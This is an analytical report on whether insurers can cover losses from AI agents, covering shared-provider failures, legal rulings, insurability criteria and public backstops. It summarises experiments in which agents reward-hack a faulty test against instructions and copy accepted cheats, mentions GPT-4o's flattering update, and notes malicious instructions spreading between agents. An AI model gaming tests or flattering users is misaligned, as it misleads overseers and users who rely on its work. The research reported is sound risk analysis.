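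Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, though without giving figures, that a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss would be more than customers would plausibly pay. They compared 55 AI threats with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covers a model provider's failure across many policyholders.

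Claims records are also a poor guide to the chance of a shared failure. If that chance is 1% a year, an insurer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure in ten years. The pure premium calculated from its records would then be $1,500, less than half the right figure. With one failure in those ten years, it would be $21,350, about six times the right figure. Pooling data with other insurers would hardly help, because their records would cover the same ten years.

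### Outages and withdrawals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Google is in both groups, so a failure there could reach a firm through its model or its cloud service. These shares don't translate directly into insured losses, because a provider with few customers could still run most of the agents that handle payments.

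A provider may also have to withdraw a working model. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government cited security concerns. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the US from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the order.

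*AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report from the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube, calls this the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. No estimate of the insured loss appears to be public, and it may well have been small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few firms could have come to rely on it, and the order named only the two newest models. Withdrawing a model that firms had relied on for a year would probably cost far more. Some of those firms might then find that their policies cover technical failures but not a provider switching off a working model.

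### Flawed updates and common vulnerabilities

In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. An agent with a flawed update keeps working, so firms may take longer to notice the fault than they would an outage.

Even a widespread fault may cost insurers nothing if each firm's loss is below its deductible. Suppose an update makes agents at 2,000 firms wrongly approve one refund request in 200. If the firms together receive 2 million requests a day and the average refund is $50, they lose $3.5 million in a week. That is an average of $1,750 per firm, far below a $25,000 deductible. Insurers need to worry most about shared faults that also cause large losses at each firm.

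Attackers could exploit a vulnerability at many firms at once. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Researchers have also shown that malicious instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another. So far, attacks that could reach nearly all agents have been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Laux and colleagues add that programmers who use AI may end up using the same code libraries, so a flaw in one library could affect firms that use different AI providers.

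An attack may become more likely as a model becomes more popular. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, models an attacker whose reward rises with the number of agents on a shared model while the cost of the attack stays the same. More agents make an attack more attractive, so the 1% in the example could rise as the model gains customers. The economists describe the work as preliminary, and their numbers are illustrative.

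### Court rulings

A court ruling can raise the cost of many claims without any new failure. Suppose an insurer has 400 open liability claims and has set aside $75,000 for each, or $30 million in total. An appeals court then rules that deployers are liable for a type of agent error, in cases they had expected to win. If the average cost per claim rises by 40%, the insurer needs another $12 million. Neither technical safeguards nor using several model providers would prevent this.

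The evidence is strongest for this source of accumulation, although it comes from older kinds of insurance. The *Keene* ruling on asbestos made insurers liable under policies they had sold decades earlier. Trout and colleagues attribute the liability insurance crisis of the 1980s partly to unexpected changes in legal doctrine.

### Agents that copy each other

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents were given programming problems to solve. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it. Only 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared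 with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't reliably stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters reached 30% within four rounds in networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

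The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so an insurer shouldn't assume that one company's models are always safer.

An insurer that tested a single GPT-5.6-luna agent would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. The experiments provide less evidence about accumulation, because agents that share a work record usually belong to the same firm, so their mistakes would cause a loss for only one policyholder. The behaviour would affect other policyholders only if it spread through something that several firms' agents read, such as a public code repository. Trout and colleagues describe social networks where people already let their personal agents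 interact freely. Odd behaviour on these networks has not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses, but they estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

### Errors that different providers share

An insurer could try to limit accumulation by covering firms that use different providers. If the 10,000 firms were split equally among three models, and each model had an independent 1% chance of failure, the minimum standard deviation would fall from $19,750 to about $11,400, while the expected loss would stay the same.

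The benefit is smaller if models from different companies make the same mistakes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its true value, then compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more closely the remaining parts of their trades matched. Whether the models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

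Averaging over many models removed only about half of the variance in these trades, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.48. If failures at different providers had the same correlation, the minimum standard deviation would be about $15,900 with three providers and about $13,600 even with an unlimited number. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between insured losses at different providers.

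The finding about capability is more convincing than the finding about providers. The seven models make 21 pairs, but in only about three are both models from the same company, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect of sharing a provider. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the results are less certain than 21 independent comparisons would be.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a stock market in which they gave every agent commentary falsely claiming that the stock's stated value was 25–30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. This happened with all three models tested, which came from Anthropic and Google. With mixed commentary, the agents kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. Real markets are far more complicated, but the simulation shows how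 a false data source could mislead agents from several providers.

In research reported by Rosanes (2026) in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen also warn that losses can spread even where providers differ. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that different providers may use the same underlying model. It also warns that insurers could themselves make the same errors, for example if the model they all use to read claims files mistakes a threat to sue for a lawsuit.

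### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost insurers

Cyber insurers have already paid claims from single failures that hit many policyholders. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers at companies around the world. The US and UK governments blamed the Russian military. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

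| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | $4 billion | $50–60 million | Under 2% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Over $3 billion | About 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (Fortune 500 except Microsoft) | $5.4 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion | 10–20% |

The 2017 figures come from Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* and the CrowdStrike estimates come from Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages. The CrowdStrike row covers only large US companies, so the worldwide loss was higher.

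Much of the difference between economic and insured loss comes from firms without suitable cover. The shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx had large NotPetya losses but no cyber insurance, according to Verisk's *PCS Global Risk Loss Report 2017*. Other losses exceeded policy limits. The largest cyber programmes then offered about $500 million of cover, while the drug company Merck lost more than $1 billion. Parametrix attributed the low insured share of the CrowdStrike loss to large deductibles and low limits. Many cyber policies also pay for lost income only after an outage lasts several hours.

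Insurers also disputed some claims. Zurich rejected a $100 million property insurance claim from the food company Mondelez, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" (Brookings, *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance*). In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a similar exclusion did not excuse Merck's property insurers from paying.

According to *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018), about 90% of NotPetya's insured loss came from silent coverage, meaning policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyber losses. An insurer that checked only its cyber policies could have missed most of its exposure. The same could easily happen with AI agents, because most current cover for them is silent. Merck alone accounted for about $2 billion of the insured loss, so NotPetya's cost to insurers depended heavily on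 one customer.

### How far backups and quick fixes help

Trout and colleagues give good reasons to expect smaller losses than in the worked example. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. Each provider also runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Developers patch flaws quickly and rebuild much of their software every few months, so claims from a hidden fault have less time to accumulate than asbestos claims did.

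A working backup can reduce a shared loss far more than extra policies can. If 80% of the 10,000 firms had one and avoided any extra loss, a failure year would cost $412 million instead of $2 billion. The minimum standard deviation would fall from $19,750 to about $3,950.

Backups are less useful if many policyholders need them at once. If a provider with 30% of the market fails and its customers move to the others, demand on those providers rises by about 43%, which could cause a second outage. The backup model may also handle the deployer's instructions differently, and the insurer may never have tested that model.

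Fixing a fault quickly doesn't undo the damage it has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. An agent can similarly send thousands of payments before its provider notices a fault.

According to Actuarial Review, the academic Tom Johansmeyer argues that cyber events have a lower maximum loss than other systemic risks because they can be reversed. Firms can often restore deleted files from backups, as Replit's customer did. But they may be unable to recover money that an agent sent to strangers or personal data that it published.

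Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't reduce the shared risk from irreversible actions, so only prevention can. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't stop such an action in time. That may be true of an agent that acts within seconds, but a deployer can require approval before large payments or bulk deletions.

The value of each defence depends on the cause:

| Shared cause | Backup from another provider | Quick fix |
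|---|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal | Helps if the deployer has tested it | Can end an outage; a government order may last weeks |
| Flawed update | Helps once someone notices the fault | Stops further damage |
| Common vulnerability | Helps if the backup lacks the flaw | Helps if it comes before an attack |
| Court ruling | No effect | No effect |
| Behaviour spreading between agents | Helps if the other model resists it | Early warnings can slow the spread |
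| Error common to many models | Little effect | Each provider has to fix its own model |

### Mapping shared dependence

A property insurer can look up which houses stand in a hurricane's path and how strong the wind was. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no obvious scale of severity. To estimate how much one failure could cost, an insurer would need to know for each customer:

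- the provider, model and version behind every agent, including agents inside software it has bought
- the cloud company and region where the agents run
- the connectors, payment services, data sources and code libraries they use
- what the agents can change, and what an hour without them would cost
- whether model updates take effect automatically or only after the deployer has tested them
- which backup would take over, and when the deployer last tested it
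- which other firms' agents they deal with, and how much business passes between them
- the limit, deductible, waiting period and AI wording of every policy the insurer has sold it, including property and liability policies

Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud services and tools. Laux and colleagues explain that cyber insurers' existing methods aren't enough to track this. An external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily show what for. Questionnaires can fill some gaps, but the answers soon go out of date, and even careful customers may not know everywhere they use AI. The insurer would need the customer's consent to access its systems regularly.

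Even a partial map would be useful. Suppose each of the 10,000 policies has a $1 million limit, and the insurer learns that 4,000 customers depend on one provider, 1,500 of them without a working backup. If the other customers' backups work, an outage at that provider could cost the insurer at most $1.5 billion, rather than the $10 billion it would have to allow for without the map.

### Accumulation models published in 2026

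CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* is a first step towards a risk model. It sorts AI events into six families, from legal disputes over an AI model's design to failures of the AI supply chain, and includes a blank grid where insurers can mark which of their policies would cover each. CyberCube calls it a framework for quantifying risk, but it gives no probabilities or loss amounts, so an insurer can't yet calculate a price from it. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers and would benefit if they decided they needed one for AI.

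CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* includes probabilities, but they come from the company's cyber model. The model gives a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio will be 10 percentage points worse than planned, and a 10% chance that it will be 20 points worse. In the worked example, a failure year would be more than 3,600 points worse than planned, so these figures are little help in assessing that kind of event.

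Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re also warns that existing methods struggle with AI accumulation. Academic models by Ross and colleagues and by Nagaraj and Lee show how shared failures could arise, but neither estimates insured losses.

Trout and colleagues want modellers to estimate the loss that an insurer would exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. Such estimates can depend heavily on a guess about the chance of failure. In the worked example, if that chance were 0.5% a year, the once-in-250-years loss would be $2 billion. At 0.3%, the failure would be expected less than once in 250 years, and the figure would drop below $50 million. Ten years of claims could hardly distinguish the two rates, because the chance of seeing no failure in that time would be 95% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower.

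## Which AI agent losses can be insured

An insurer that can't tell whether a shared failure happens once in 200 years or once in 300 can still sell cover if the policy excludes that failure. Insurers handle most difficult risks this way, excluding the part they can't bear and covering the rest. How useful such a policy is depends on how much it still covers and whether anyone would pay for it.

### Berliner's criteria and two verdicts on AI

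In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner published criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, a group of insurers' chief executives, applies nine of them to generative AI. Leung and colleagues reduced Berliner's list to six. The table matches the criteria in the two versions as closely as possible.

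| Jia and colleagues' criterion | What it asks | Closest match in the six-part version |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance? | Randomness |
| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst case? | Bounded maximum loss |
| Average loss | Is the typical loss moderate and predictable? | Assessable probability and severity |
| Loss frequency | Are there enough losses to estimate a rate? | Assessable probability and severity |
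| Information asymmetry | Does the customer know much more than the insurer? | No separate criterion |
| Adequate premium | Would both sides accept the same price? | Economic feasibility |
| Acceptable limits | Would insurers offer as much cover as customers need? | Bounded maximum loss |
| Public policy | Would society accept the cover? | No intentional acts or moral hazard |
| Legality | Does the law allow it? | None |
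| None | Do losses strike policyholders independently? | Independence |

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions. Three people coded each combination separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. Of the 1,430 combinations, 461 had a discernible position: 243 were expressly covered, 127 were unclear and 91 were excluded. The 243 is an upper bound because the team counted a threat as covered if the product's marketing named it.

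Of the eight threats assessed, invented answers and model drift met all six criteria. Model drift is a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes from what its training data described. The failure of a model that many policyholders share fared worst, because it did not meet the criteria for independence, maximum loss and economic feasibility.

The favourable ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Leung and colleagues treat invented answers as priceable partly because several insurers quote prices for covering them, but AIG also quoted prices for its early cyber cover, and an AIG executive called those prices a guess. None of the insurers selling the AI products has published figures on how the losses develop. A companion study by the same team matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents and found none for model drift, which seven products expressly cover. Only three products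 cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may well cause losses that never reach the press, but the insurers covering it can't have based their prices on public incidents.

Jia and colleagues judged maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry to be the hardest insurability criteria for generative AI to meet. They reasoned through each criterion with contributions from insurance executives, without using claims data or a formula. They call the evaluation "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion.

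Both teams consider the maximum loss a serious problem. Their differences come largely from what they chose to rate. The six-part version has no criterion for information asymmetry, so that problem could not come top. Jia and colleagues rated generative AI as a whole, including misinformation and deepfakes, while Leung and colleagues rated one threat at a time. An insurer writing a policy for one agent with one job is closer to Leung and colleagues' approach, and will usually get a more favourable rating.

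### What a contract can do about the objections

The case that AI agents are uninsurable rests on four premises:

1. Losses have no upper bound.
2. One fault can cause losses for many policyholders at once.
3. Past losses don't predict future ones.
4. Policyholders know more about their risk than the insurer does, and may take more risk once they have cover.

If all of these held for every policy, an insurer could not calculate a price or be sure of surviving a bad year. The usual contract terms deal with much of the problem, but each leaves some of the loss with the deployer or the people harmed.

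A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, even when the possible loss is unbounded. The insurer needs one limit per loss and another for the whole year, since an agent could cause fifty separate losses of $1 million. If a court awards more than the limit and the deployer goes bankrupt, the injured person may get little more than the insurer's share.

**Shared faults.** The insurer can exclude failures of the model provider, or cap its total payment for any one failure. In the earlier example of a $2 billion failure across 10,000 policies, a $200 million cap would limit each firm's payment to $20,000, a tenth of its loss. The insurer would survive, but firms that bought the policy mainly to cover outages would have wasted most of their premiums.

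When losses are unpredictable, an insurer can sell cover for three months at a time, or require the deployer to report a change of model and accept a new price. The deployer's premium may then double, or its cover may end, just as its agent becomes more dangerous. Short terms also don't protect the insurer from losses that occur after a model's release but before the insurer can change the price or end the cover.

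Adverse selection occurs when a price suits risky customers better than safe ones, so the safe ones leave. Suppose half of an insurer's customers test their AI agents and have expected losses of $2,000 a year each, while the other half don't and have expected losses of $10,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone the average of $6,000, the customers who test have good reason to leave. If they do, the insurer can expect to lose money on the rest.

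An audit can prevent this. If it costs $1,500, a careful firm pays $3,500 in total and has a much better reason to stay insured. But for a small business with expected losses of $300, the audit alone would cost five times that, so the smallest deployers may get only crude pricing or no cover.

Some evidence suggests that the differences are real. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar capability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had used different safeguards. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions found more demand for AI cover among firms that had suffered severe AI failures. This is consistent with adverse selection but doesn't prove it, because insurers can ask about past failures and set premiums accordingly.

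A deployer may take less care to prevent losses once it is insured. Insurers call this moral hazard and usually address it with a deductible, which works well for small losses but poorly for large ones. Suppose a deployer spends $30,000 a year on having staff approve its agent's actions, which prevents an average of $50,000 a year in losses. If the approvals prevent ten losses of $5,000, each would fall below a $25,000 deductible, so the deployer keeps the approvals. If they instead remove a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss that the policy would cover, the deployer would pay only the deductible if the loss occurred, an expected cost of $250 a year. It can save $30,000 a year by dropping the approvals, while the insurer's expected payments rise by almost $50,000.

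For large losses, the insurer therefore has to make the approvals a condition of cover and check the agent's logs. If the deployer breaks the condition, the insurer may refuse to pay, and an injured outsider could again go without compensation.

### Small losses from agents with a defined job

Mistaken refunds, short outages and deletions of data with a working backup come closest to meeting Berliner's criteria. They happen often enough to be counted, a permission limit can cap the loss from each one, and most are discovered quickly. Munich Re's performance guarantees have a similar structure. According to Leung and colleagues, the public terms of these guarantees include a limit for each guarantee, a premium that rises with use, and regular reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early.

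Insurance for the smallest losses is often not worth buying. If 35% of premiums go to the insurer's expenses and profit, a firm with $20,000 a year in routine agent errors would pay about $30,800 to insure them. A large firm would do better to pay for the errors itself.

The Geneva Association's survey suggests that severe failures increase businesses' demand for insurance, but frequent minor ones do not necessarily do so. Insurers can price frequent minor losses most easily, but customers have the least reason to insure them. The most promising product covers losses from around the deductible to perhaps $1 million, which are large enough to hurt a medium-sized firm but small enough for an insurer to collect a useful number of claims.

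Some losses in this group remain uncovered. For example, a deployer might lose customers because its agent was unhelpful, but an adjuster could not easily determine how many. The group excludes losses from agents with no defined job, even if those losses have been small so far, because nothing limits the size of the next one.

### Large liabilities at a single firm

A death, a ruined business or a leak of medical records can produce a claim for tens of millions of dollars. Insurers usually share such risks in a tower, in which one insurer might pay the first $10 million, another the next $15 million, and so on. This limits each insurer's loss to its own slice. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one company. He was concerned about a provider's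 mistake that affects many companies.

Underwriters can't price the upper slices of coverage from claims data because few or no losses reach them. They have to rely on scenarios, their own judgment and lawsuits over comparable injuries. They can tolerate large pricing errors as long as each slice is a small part of their business and the losses are independent. The losses would stop being independent if a court ruling made many deployers liable.

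Trout and colleagues think insurance towers for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, if the industry cooperates. That looks optimistic, because the largest standalone limit they found was $50 million, and cyber insurance took about two decades to reach towers of around $500 million. Until the towers grow, a large company would have to bear most of a billion-dollar judgment itself.

### Shared failures and the $50 billion line

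Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for failures that hit many firms, up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. They call anything larger a societal-scale risk, such as terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons or loss of control over advanced AI systems.

The paper appears to base its $50 billion line on a comparison with three events. It doesn't derive the figure from insurers' capital or the amount they would be willing to risk. It estimates US losses at some tens of billions of dollars from the CrowdStrike outage, roughly $150 billion from the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion from COVID-19. The first loss falls below the line and the other two fall above it, but the same would be true of a line at $100 billion. Elsewhere, the paper puts the limit of private capacity in the "low tens of billions" and describes societal-scale risks as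 causing direct losses of hundreds of billions.

The comparison also uses economic losses, and insurers pay only part of those. If they paid 10–30%, as in the CrowdStrike and NotPetya estimates, a $50 billion event would cost them $5 billion to $15 billion. By contrast, insured losses from September 11 were about $60 billion in today's money, according to a Congressional Research Service summary in PolicySoup's *H.R. 7128 (119th)*. Private insurers had covered terrorism without charging extra for it, and they absorbed that loss but would not keep offering the cover afterwards. Hurricane Ian cost insurers more than $50 billion in 2022 by most estimates, and they still sell hurricane cover because they can model the risk and charge for it.

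The boundary therefore depends on a risk's size, how well insurers understand it, and how much of it they have agreed to cover. For AI, it is probably far below $50 billion today, though that figure is a reasonable rough guess at what a mature market might bear. AIUC also has an interest in where the boundary falls, since a government guarantee for the largest losses would make it safer to sell cover for the rest.

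Below the line, Leung and colleagues rank six arrangements by how soon they expect them to form. Providers already promise to compensate customers for some copyright claims, and deployers can pay for a second model provider. Next come insurers owned by their customers, then reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and finally a government guarantee. Leung and colleagues predict that insurers will write more exclusions and low sub-limits for provider failures before any public scheme appears. This is plausible because an insurer can change its policy wording on its own, while a pool's members must agree on what counts as a provider failure.

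### Who could pay for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues suggest four models for covering losses that ordinary insurance policies can't. Two of them exist in US law, for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

| | Pays first | Pays next | If that runs out | Price before any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability | Private insurers, $500 million per site | All reactor owners, about $15 billion, plus a surcharge of up to 5% | Congress decides | About $1.1 million a year for a one-reactor site; nothing for the second layer |
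| Terrorism insurance | The insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premium in the covered lines | The government 80%, the insurer 20% | No payment above $100 billion a year | Insurers charge customers but pay the government nothing |
| Developers' mutual (proposed) | The developer that caused the loss | All members | Reinsurers or government, if they agree | Contributions based on inspections |
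| Catastrophe bond | The insurer, up to an agreed point | Investors, up to the value of the bond | The insurer again | A modelled expected loss plus a margin |

#### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with the lack of loss data mainly by postponing payment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that if an accident costs more than $500 million, each owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. These contributions, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) calls "retrospective premiums", can be set without estimating the chance of an accident.

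Insurers do have to price the first layer in advance. At $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, they would break even with one full payment every 455 site-years, ignoring expenses and smaller claims. They can hardly confirm that rate from claims. The Three Mile Island accident cost the insurance pools about $71 million, including legal costs.

US property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but a separate scheme covers the public's claims. Some insurers are adding AI exclusions without a similar scheme to cover the claims they exclude.

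A version for AI developers would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear scheme, which spreads its second layer over 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion. A serious AI accident might also cut the income of all five at once, if customers lost trust in the technology. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes Europe's smaller nuclear scheme, whose private, national and international layers provide at least €700 million, €500 million and €300 million respectively. The paper also warns that the parties could dispute what counts as an AI incident, which is rarely a problem with a damaged reactor.

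Critics say the nuclear scheme subsidises the industry. Its layers total about $16 billion, so an accident costing $100 billion would leave taxpayers or the victims to bear about $84 billion. Trout and colleagues reply that the scheme has earned the government a modest net income. That doesn't settle the matter, because an insurer can make a profit until a catastrophe happens. Two of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could benefit from a similar cap on what developers pay.

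#### Terrorism

After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from commercial policies. Construction projects stopped because lenders required terrorism cover (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee*, 2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the act, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, customers can decline it, and the government shares the largest losses.

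An insurer with $1 billion of premiums in the covered lines and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million and may recover some of it later through a surcharge on policyholders. As with the second nuclear layer, nobody has to price the government's share in advance.

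The scheme brought insurers back, but they still depend on it. The Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* reports that when the Act briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically. The senator was arguing for renewal, but the filed exclusions show that insurers had prepared to withdraw cover. The Act now runs to the end of 2027. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) reports that the House voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034.

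Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. The problem would be worse for AI, because a developer decides how thoroughly to test a model before release, whereas an office owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. A free guarantee would give the developer less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures or premiums in return, and could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models. Insurers might be able to use these scores to rank developers, but not to work out how often a catastrophe will happen.

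The existing Act would not cover an agent's accident, because it applies only to acts that the government certifies as terrorism. This limit is also a problem for cyber insurers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that terrorism is probably a fraction of the risk that companies want cyber insurance to cover, and proposed a separate federal reinsurance programme. The Act also requires the U.S. Treasury to collect data from participating insurers every year. That requirement would be worth copying for AI, because it could produce some of the missing exposure records even if no catastrophe occurred.

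#### A developers' mutual

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants. Trout and colleagues propose another for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. If they form a mutual that shares losses equally, each has about a 5% chance a year of having to pay, usually $2 billion. Each developer's expected cost is still $100 million a year, but an accident at one company costs each member at most $2 billion. But if all five use a technique that fails everywhere at once, the total loss is $50 billion and each pays $10 billion, the same as without the mutual.

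Members would have a strong reason to inspect each other because they would pay for each other's mistakes. But they would also be close competitors, whereas many nuclear utilities served separate regions. Developers might refuse to reveal how their models work, or use safety rules to hold back a rival.

They may not join voluntarily either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring a few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for specific catastrophic risks. It warns that the largest would insure themselves if the law let them use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive would probably not stop its parent from taking more risk. But if the law banned captives and no other insurer offered cover, the requirement could halt AI development altogether, which the paper regards as a hollow victory for safety.

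#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass large losses to investors. Suppose an insurer issues a $100 million bond that pays out if a particular provider's models are unavailable for 48 hours. Investors put $100 million into a trust and receive interest plus a fee from the insurer. If the outage happens, the insurer receives the $100 million. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to rely on a reinsurer that could go bankrupt in the same crisis.

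To price a catastrophe bond, issuers typically hire a specialist firm to model the risk, according to *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025). If the firm puts the chance of an outage at 1% a year, the expected loss is $1 million, but investors who distrust the estimate might demand $6 million. Some researchers hope that trading in such bonds would reveal what investors know about AI risks. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because investors know far less than the developers do.

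The bond in this example would pay nothing if a flawed update left the models running but made them send money to the wrong accounts. Leung and colleagues say AI catastrophe bonds don't exist because of this problem, since nobody has found a measurable event that closely matches insured losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that even in cyber insurance, where the modelling is more advanced, the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

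### Catastrophes that developers could never pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer with $100 billion in assets would lose no more from a $500 billion catastrophe than from a $100 billion one. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the larger catastrophe. Compulsory insurance wouldn't fix this if no insurer offered more than a few billion dollars of coverage.

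Weil and colleagues propose charging developers before a catastrophe happens, through larger punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system causes a minor accident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the $500 billion catastrophe. A court could add $500 million to the award, which the developer could afford. This would restore some of the incentive, but the court would have to estimate that probability without the data that insurers also lack. If the right figure were 1 in 100,000, the fair addition would be $5 million.

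The government would probably end up paying for much of any catastrophe that society survived, whether or not it had promised to. Trout and colleagues argue that it should therefore set the terms in advance, while it can still ask for safety measures in return. The argument is sound if those measures are strict enough to outweigh the guarantee's tendency to make developers less careful. No such scheme could cover human extinction, which some experts fear advanced AI could cause, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.
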